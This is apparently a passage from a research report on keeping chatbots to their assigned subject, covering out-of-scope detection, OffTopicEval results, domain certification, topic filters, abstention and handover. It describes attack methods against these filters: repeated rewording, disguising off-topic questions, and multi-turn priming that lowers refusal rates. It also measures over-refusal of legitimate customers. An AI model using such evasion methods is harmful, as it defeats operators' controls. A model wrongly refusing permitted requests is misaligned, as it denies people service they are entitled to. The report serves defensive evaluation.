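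Part of this gap exists because Claude rejects requests more readily. The reported scores imply that it wrongly rejected about 3.5% of supported requests, compared with about 0.2% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa would have caught more out-of-domain requests with a stricter threshold. Claude also chose the right intent for fewer supported requests (89.2%, compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa). Because CLINC150 has been public since 2019, Claude may have been trained on some of it.

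Claude is easier to update than RoBERTa. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the intents and tested it on the other half. It scored 0%, because it couldn't output a label that was missing from its training. Claude, given only the list of intents for each half, scored about 94% on both. An airline that starts selling car rentals could therefore add a line to the list instead of collecting examples and retraining. Claude is slower, though, typically taking about a second per request compared with RoBERTa's 2.4 milliseconds. At $0.25 per 1,000 requests, using Claude to filter the airline's 10,000 daily requests would cost $2.50 a day.

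Out-of-scope requests can be harder to detect in real traffic than in CLINC150. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), Zaera, Popa and colleagues used a small classifier for clear requests and sent uncertain ones to Llama 3.1 8B, which chose one of the three most likely intents or rejected them all. They fine-tuned Llama without real out-of-scope requests by pairing supported requests with three wrong intents and training the model to reject all three.

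Zaera and colleagues tested the system on 6,492 requests from a deployed dialogue system. When Llama checked every request, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope requests it caught from 40% to 70%. But only 51% of the requests it rejected were out of scope, close to the 49% in the airline example. On public data from the live chatbots of a mattress retailer, a fitness supplement retailer and an online gaming company, the system caught 74% to 84% of out-of-scope requests.

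A longer list of intents may also make detection harder. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that language models detected out-of-scope requests better when they had fewer intents to consider. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) tested a much smaller filter, which draws boundaries around clusters of known requests and rejects anything outside them. It beat seven earlier methods, but every method's score fell as the number of known intents grew. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to growing overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. Some of it may instead come from the makeup of the test, because each intent counted as known left fewer out-of-scope requests, which gives false alarms more weight in the score.

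### Requests close to the boundary

Out-of-domain requests are hardest to detect when they resemble supported ones. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this resemblance affects a filter that reads a language model's activations before the model answers. The filter is a linear probe like those described earlier, but it detects out-of-domain requests instead of wrong answers.

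The operator chooses a permitted false-alarm share ε, scores M in-domain requests that the probe hasn't seen and sets the threshold so that about that share would fail. The following guarantee then holds for later in-domain requests:

probability of a false alarm ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

With ε at 5% and 999 requests, the limit is 5.1%. The guarantee assumes that later requests resemble those used to set the threshold. It limits only false alarms, not the number of out-of-domain requests that get through.

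The filter caught 94% of banking questions when only travel questions were in scope. Li and colleagues then divided the intents in Banking77, a collection of customer questions to a bank, into 38 supported and 39 unsupported ones. The same type of filter caught only 4% of the unsupported questions, no better than stopping requests at random. In a separate comparison on Banking77, this type of filter had an AUROC of 0.96, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the exact test and the examples it learns from.

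In the difficult Banking77 test, the best alternative scoring method, which measured distance from the supported requests, caught 18% of the unsupported questions. It also blocked all 500 supported questions that a language model had reworded without changing their meaning. A filter like this could turn away customers who phrase an ordinary question in an unusual way.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also found these near misses much harder to detect than requests on distant subjects, because they share the style and wording of supported requests. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) built two datasets to test requests that belong to the chatbot's general subject but match none of its intents. Pre-trained models did badly on these requests, especially when the intents were very specific and had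 few training examples.

### Searching for the requests that pass

A filter's average performance makes it look safer than it is against an attacker, who can keep trying until a request gets through. If a filter catches 90% of out-of-domain requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs 299 attempts, which is still manageable for someone patient.

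The average miss rate also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose 90% of an assistant's out-of-domain traffic is chit-chat and 10% is look-alikes, and the filter performs as well as the best version in Zheng and colleagues' Bixby tests. It would miss 7.6% of the chit-chat and 71.7% of the look-alikes, for an average of 14%. But an attacker has no reason to send chit-chat, and one who sends only look-alikes would have a 92% chance of getting at least one of two requests past the filter.

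An attacker can tell immediately whether a request got past the filter, because a refusal looks different from an answer. Finding a gap in the filter therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer, whereas finding a weak topic does. Many filters also give the same request the same score every time, so a wording that passes once will keep passing until the operator changes the filter.

An attacker who gets a question past the filter still needs the chatbot to give an answer they can exploit. To harm other customers, the attacker also needs those customers' questions to pass the filter, and the customers choose their own words. Questions that customers naturally ask an airline may pass because they are likely to resemble supported ones.

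### Inputs designed to mislead the filter

An attacker may also alter a request to deceive the filter. Most of the evidence on this comes from image recognition. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) altered images too slightly to change what they showed. These alterations could make a detector accept an unfamiliar image or reject a familiar one. They defeated several standard detectors and raised one detector's error rate by 95.5 percentage points.

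Training the detector on deliberately altered examples helps it resist attacks. Chen and colleagues trained on altered versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which improved AUROC under attack by up to 58.4 percentage points. *HALO* (2025) found that training on ordinary unfamiliar images worked very well on unaltered images but gave no meaningful protection against attacks.

Even specially trained detectors remain vulnerable. In *RODEO* (2025), the strongest attack lowered one such detector's average AUROC from 0.874 to 0.693. A black-box attack, which has no access to the detector's internals, lowered it only to 0.856. This is encouraging for an airline, since visitors to its website normally have no such access.

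Some measures can understate how much an attack weakens a detector. When *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a detector against a stronger attack, the detector's FPR95 doubled while its area under the curve fell by only 6.7%. An operator who looked only at the area under the curve might think the detector had largely withstood the attack.

These results don't transfer directly to chatbots, because nobody can change a word by a fraction of a percent, as the researchers did with the brightness of a pixel. But users can reword a request freely, and the reworded questions in the SCOPE tests show that wording alone can change a filter's decision. Li and colleagues tested their filter on fixed sets of requests and left the study of users who adapt to it for future work.

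### Weak topics that look in-domain

Even a perfect out-of-domain filter would not protect weak topics inside the chatbot's domain, because it checks whether a request resembles those the chatbot is meant to answer, not whether the chatbot can answer it correctly. The questions from Moffatt and the Cursor customer would both have passed the filter.

SNGP has the same limitation. It measures a request's distance from the classifier's training requests, which don't indicate whether the airline's documents contain the answer. A question about taking a cello into the cabin of a partner airline may be very close to hundreds of training requests about baggage, so the filter will pass it with high confidence even if no document mentions the rule.

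An operator that widens its chatbot's scope, for instance to car rentals, also has to set the filter to accept questions on the new topic. If the operator doesn't give the chatbot the rental terms at the same time, this change removes the only protection the filter offered on that topic.

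## Keeping a general-purpose model to its assigned subject

Unlike a chatbot built on intents, a language model can say something on nearly any subject. An airline's chatbot that runs on one may answer a question about tax law, and the answer may be right. Training doesn't limit the model to air travel, so the operator has to set the scope through the system prompt and added controls.

### Obedience to instructions about scope

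The OffTopicEval benchmark measures how well models follow such instructions. Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for hotel bookings. Each prompt describes the assistant's role, lists what it may and may not do, warns against attempts to change its rules and supplies a standard refusal. The assistants then received three kinds of question in English, Chinese and Hindi:

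- **In-domain questions.** ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 for each assistant, and three people checked that they were in scope.
- **Plain off-topic questions.** All the assistants received the same 3,351 factual questions from MMLU, on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy.
- **Disguised off-topic questions.** A language model rewrote the plain questions to look like routine work for each assistant. The underlying question stayed the same.

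The score is the harmonic mean of the share of in-domain questions accepted (A) and the share of off-topic questions refused (R):

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Qwen-3 235B, a large Chinese model with public weights, accepted 99.05% of the in-domain questions in English. It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of the disguised ones. R, the average of these two refusal rates, is 64.01%, so the score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77.

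| Model (English questions) | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
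| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |

Models with similar scores can have opposite faults. Qwen-3 235B and GPT-4o mini score less than one point apart, but Qwen answers most disguised questions, while GPT-4o mini turns away 35% of the customers it should serve. An operator therefore needs all three percentages.

How well a model keeps to its subject also depends on the language. Qwen-3 235B refused 61.57% of the disguised questions in Hindi, more than twice its rate in English, and still accepted nearly all the in-domain ones. Mistral 24B refused 97% of the disguised questions in Hindi, but it also refused about half of the in-domain questions.

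Getting a chatbot to answer one off-topic question can make it more likely to answer another. Lei and colleagues gave a human resources assistant a disguised off-topic question that the model was known to answer, then asked another off-topic question in the same conversation. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate for plain questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Gemma-3 27B still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 74% to 23%.

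These figures measure how well a model keeps to its assigned subject, and are little guide to how well it knows other subjects. Qwen-3 30B correctly answered 85.3% of a set of MMLU questions in their original form and 70.9% after Lei and colleagues disguised them for the banking assistant. Most answers that the benchmark counts as failures are therefore probably correct. They are of little use to an attacker who wants false answers, but would suit someone who wants free computing.

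A correct answer can still harm the operator. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a user asking an assistant for clinical research software for treatment advice. Giving that advice could breach regulations or professional norms even if it is technically correct.

Results also depend heavily on how the test is set up. Llama 3.1 8B refused 25% of the plain MMLU questions in OffTopicEval, but 99% of MMLU questions in one test in *PVDetector* (2026). The *PVDetector* test used different system prompts and told the model to begin by stating whether it would answer. That instruction may have encouraged refusals.

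### Restating the instructions or the question

Lei and colleagues suspected that a long off-topic message weakens the effect of the preceding system prompt. They tried two short instructions placed after the customer's message. One tells the model to disregard the text above and return to the system prompt. The other tells it to reduce the customer's question to its simplest form before deciding whether to answer, which tends to remove wording that disguises an off-topic request.

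| Model | Addition | In-domain accepted | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | Return to the instructions | 99.62% → 98.29% | 4.21% → 85.43% |
| GPT-5 | Simplify the question | 99.05% → 98.40% | 63.35% → 74.52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Simplify the question | 96.67% → 81.93% | 37.32% → 70.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Return to the instructions | 96.67% → 56.57% | 37.32% → 93.81% |

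The first addition has almost no downside for Llama, but it would make Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse far too many legitimate questions. With the 9,500 in-domain requests a day from the earlier airline example, the number of wrongly refused customers would rise from about 320 to about 4,130. The additions are easy to try, but an operator has to test them on both in-domain and off-topic questions, in every language its customers use.

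The length of the system prompt also affects how often a model refuses. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions when given only the first of the prompt's eight paragraphs, 85% when given six, and 71% when given all eight.

Fine-tuning worked less well. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 examples of questions to answer or refuse, and both models' scores fell. The small Qwen-3 4B dropped from 50.92 to 8.89 because it refused almost nothing after training.

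### Newer models and mixed requests

OffTopicEval tested models from 2025 and earlier. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in seven leading models given the rules of organisations in eight industries. The models handled over 95% of permitted requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of prohibited requests designed to be difficult.

Honest customers also cause problems, because they may ask questions that fall under different rules in the same message. For example, a customer might ask what a food product contains and whether it is safe for someone with diabetes. The company may want its chatbot to answer the first part but withhold medical advice on the second. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one rule. Errors were about three times as common in those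 cases as in the others.

They then wrote 900 requests of this kind for 30 imaginary companies. Each request had a checklist of what the reply had to include and avoid. The table shows the share of replies that broke the checklist, overall and for two types of request.

| Model | All requests | Part of the request is out of scope | The chatbot must transfer the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.9% | 13.2% | 22.0% |
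| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.3% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 21.2% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.3% | 46.4% | 53.3% |

Five models also received requests that tested the same rules one at a time, with error rates of only 2.4% to 4.2%. An operator that tests each rule separately could therefore conclude its chatbot is reliable and still see it fail on ordinary mixed requests.

The requests were deliberately hard, so ordinary error rates should be lower, but the automated judge missed 30% of the errors that people found in a sample. Liu and colleagues also sent 30 similar requests to each of three live chatbots run by American cities, and 44 of the 90 replies were wrong.

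### A guarantee based on two models

No test can cover every prompt an attacker might write. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called VALID, which gives a mathematical limit that holds for all prompts. VALID checks the finished reply instead of the request, and uses two language models. The main model writes the reply. A much smaller guide model is trained only on text in the chatbot's domain and never sees the customer's message.

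Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model gives reply y to prompt x, G(y) the guide's probability for the same words, and N the number of tokens in the reply. The software accepts the reply if

log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ k × N

where k is a threshold that the operator chooses. If the ratio is too high, the main model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the chatbot abstains.

In one of the paper's examples, the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in an in-domain reply and 0.01 in an off-topic one. The ratio per token is 2 for the in-domain reply and 10 for the off-topic one, and the base-2 logarithms are 1 and 3.3. A threshold of k = 2 would accept the in-domain reply and reject the off-topic one.

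For every possible prompt x, the probability that the whole system gives reply y is then limited:

P(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The limit follows from the test. If the main model's probability for a reply exceeds 2^(kN) × G(y), the software rejects that reply. Otherwise, the reply has at most that probability on each of the T attempts. For an off-topic reply of ten tokens in the example, with one attempt, the limit is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. A prompt that makes the main model almost certain to write the reply raises the ratio, so the software rejects the reply.

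The guarantee limits the probability of each exact reply separately. An attacker usually doesn't care about the wording, and the same off-topic answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways whose small probabilities add up. Emde and colleagues consider that sum impossible to compute in practice, so they report the highest limit in a sample of off-topic replies. Even with a reported limit of one in 100,000, more than one request in 100,000 could therefore produce an off-topic answer.

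Tests of the method on medical questions used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide model about one-fortieth its size. The threshold that best separated medical from off-topic replies rejected 99% of the off-topic ones and 1% of the medical ones. Guaranteeing that every sampled off-topic reply had a probability below one in 100,000 required rejecting 15% of the medical answers. At that limit, the system's score on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of one in 10 billion, it fell to 47.7%.

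Because the guide isn't given the question, it can misclassify a short reply. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, but it is off topic and terrible advice if the user asked how often somebody should shower. The guide may accept it in both cases because the text is the same. Training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer would reduce this problem.

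The guide may also fail to distinguish a statement from its opposite. The false bereavement policy in the Air Canada case was worded like an ordinary airline refund policy, so a guide trained on such language would probably have accepted it. The method also needs the main model's token probabilities, which some developers don't provide.

### Following a request through the model

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, a paper from May 2026, checks the request instead. It uses the path that a request takes through the model's internal features:

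1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts, turns the activations at each layer into about 16,000 features. One might respond to terms about company takeovers, for example.
2. The software averages each feature over the request, discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest at each layer.
3. From in-domain examples, it estimates P(j | i), the probability that feature j is active in one layer when feature i was active in the layer before.
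4. It scores a new request by averaging −ln P(j | i) over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. A high score means an unusual path, so the software rejects the request or sends it elsewhere.

A pair with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the average, and one with a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9. The method needs no off-topic examples and doesn't change the model, but the operator must have white-box access.

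With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and newsgroup posts as the domain, the feature-path method had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on distant material such as film reviews. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities that a general model and a version fine-tuned on the domain give to the request, scored at least 0.99. The feature-path method was better at separating one category of news from the others, scoring 0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the simpler method.

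On CLINC150, which is closest to customer service, the feature paths did badly, with an AUROC of 0.74. Catching 95% of the unsupported requests would have meant stopping 83% of the supported ones. A Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters reduced that share to 48%. According to the paper, the features are too coarse to distinguish 150 narrow intents. SNGP, the distance-based classifier described earlier, reached an AUROC of 0.97 with the much older BERT, although it had the advantage of learning from labelled intents.

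The features help an operator understand the gate's mistakes. When the domain was business news, the gate accepted some technology articles, such as one about Intel's profits. Features for financial results were active in these articles, so the errors reflected a real overlap between the categories.

### Topic filters on the market

Operators can also buy a topic filter. Amazon's Bedrock service lets an operator describe up to 30 topics to deny. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* rules out negative definitions such as "All contents except medical information". An airline can therefore block car rentals and tax advice, but it can't define a denied topic as everything except air travel, so an attacker only has to find a subject that isn't on the list. NVIDIA sells a topic control model that instead keeps conversations to approved topics.

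*Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports NVIDIA's own measurements. The first control raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83% and added about half a second to each reply. Further controls brought detection close to 99%. These figures combine topic control with filters for harmful content and jailbreaks, so they don't show how well topic control works alone.

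Few independent measurements of these products exist, and research on similar filters gives reason for caution. *Fence* (2026) compared several off-topic filters on 200 user queries, 46 of which should have been stopped. It used macro F1, which averages detection quality for queries that should be stopped and queries that should be let through, and is 1 for a perfect filter. GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, barely above the score of about 0.43 for a filter that lets everything through. A model with only 1 billion parameters scored 0.66 after training on artificial examples for that application.

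Published scores may also be too high. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters for harmful content and reports a performance drop of 57.2% on new prompts. It suggests that public test questions may have leaked into the filters' training data. Topic filters could have the same problem, so operators should test them on their own customers' questions.

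### Answering only from documents

None of these controls protects weak topics within the assigned subject. For those topics, the chatbot needs the right information or a way to detect when that information is missing.

The easiest approach is to instruct the model to answer only from the operator's documents. Kaya and colleagues found that 33% of the system prompts they studied were based on a template with this rule. The rule's weakness is that the model has to judge whether the documents are sufficient.

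Other systems add a check outside the model. *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism* (2025) describes a tourism chatbot for the Taiwanese city of Hsinchu that first sorts requests into tourism and other subjects. It then compares the question with the retrieved passages and requires a similarity of at least 0.70 for the best match. This stops questions that resemble nothing in the documents. It probably wouldn't stop the earlier question about a rental-car deposit, because that question retrieves a similar passage about group flights.

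*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a support chatbot for the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures. A language model first filters out messages that are clearly off topic. If a question passes the filter but the retrieved passages don't answer it, the chatbot is instructed to say so and refer the user to the support team.

An operator can go further and have the model choose an approved answer instead of writing one. The customer service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) matches each question to an entry in a list of known issues and takes the reply from that entry. A chatbot that used such replies unchanged couldn't invent a policy, but it could still pick the wrong entry. In one test, search software alone ranked the right entry first about 57% of the time, compared with about 81% when a language model read the candidate entries and related rules.

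### Learning to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain. This can keep hallucination rates low on factual questions, as with Gemini 4 Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience. Customers' questions, however, are also often incomplete or ambiguous. *EARS* (2026) reviews the research and cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test in which even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained. It also describes Abstain-R1, a 2026 method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to abstain and ask for the missing details. For example, asking an airline's customer for the booking class is more useful to them than refusing to answer.

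An operator can instead set a confidence threshold below which the chatbot doesn't answer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) chose thresholds that guaranteed, with high probability, an error rate of at most 20% among the answers given. Under this guarantee, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, but only 43.6% of those in TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Most other combinations of model and test had no threshold that met the 20% limit, and none had one that met a 10% limit.

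Few companies would accept an error rate of 20%. Testing against a stricter limit takes many more questions, because a small sample can't rule out a moderate error rate.

The thresholds also failed when the subject changed. With a threshold set on ARC for a 20% limit, Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the TruthfulQA questions and got almost half of those wrong. An airline that sets its threshold on flight questions could have the same problem when customers ask about car rentals, and an attacker would look for such weak topics.

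### When to call a person

Handing a doubtful question to an employee is more helpful than refusing it, but it costs money. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision as a choice between two costs. If p is the probability that the chatbot's answer is right, and the employee always answers correctly, a handover is cheaper when

p < 1 − (cost of a handover / cost of a wrong answer)

If handing a question to a person costs $5 and a wrong answer about a refund costs $50 on average, the chatbot should hand over any refund question it is less than 90% confident of answering correctly. For a question about in-flight meals, where a mistake costs perhaps $10, the threshold is 50%. This rule requires calibrated confidence, but the paper found that language models misjudge their own accuracy. Models also varied substantially in how readily they handed questions over.

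Ordinary software can make the final decision instead. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, the language model can suggest a handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. The rules take into account the state of the conversation, including earlier clarifications and requests for a person, so a single keyword isn't enough to trigger a handover.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports good results for a system that questions customers and routes them to the right team. More than 90% of its transfers were necessary, and it made more than 90% of the transfers that were needed. But the first figure depends on what share of customers need a person. If half of the test cases did, the system transferred about 10% of the others unnecessarily. At that rate, it would make 450 necessary transfers and 950 unnecessary ones in the airline example, where 500 of 10,000 requests need special treatment.

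Handovers and abstentions also show an operator which topics the chatbot covers poorly. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI agents, has the agent record a reason each time it abstains, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. A high abstention rate may mean that documents or tools are missing. If an airline's chatbot abstains on 40 questions about rental deposits in a week, the airline knows to add a document about them.

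### Which control protects which topics

The next table applies these controls to the cells of the coverage and scope table. It leaves out in-scope topics with good coverage, which need no protection.

| Control | In scope, thin coverage | Out of scope, good coverage | Out of scope, thin coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about scope | No | Yes, though disguised questions often get through | Yes, with the same weakness |
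| Topic filter or feature-based gate | No | Yes, if the request looks off topic | Yes, if the request looks off topic |
| Domain certification | No | Yes, unless the reply would also fit the domain | Yes, unless the reply would also fit the domain |
| Answering only from documents | Yes, if the model recognises the gap | Yes, if the documents don't cover the topic | Yes, if the model recognises the gap |
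| Trained abstention | Yes, if the model is uncertain | No | Yes, if the model is uncertain |
| Handover to staff | Yes, if low confidence or a rule triggers it | Only if a rule covers the topic | Yes, if low confidence or a rule triggers it |

An airline that wants protection in all three columns could combine a topic filter with a rule to answer only from documents. Together they would wrongly refuse more customers than either would alone, nearly all of them with in-scope questions that the chatbot could have answered. If the filter stops 5% of those questions and the document rule refuses 10% of the rest, the chatbot turns away 14.5%, or about 1,380 of 9,500 customers a day. At five minutes each, employees would need 115 hours a day to handle them all.
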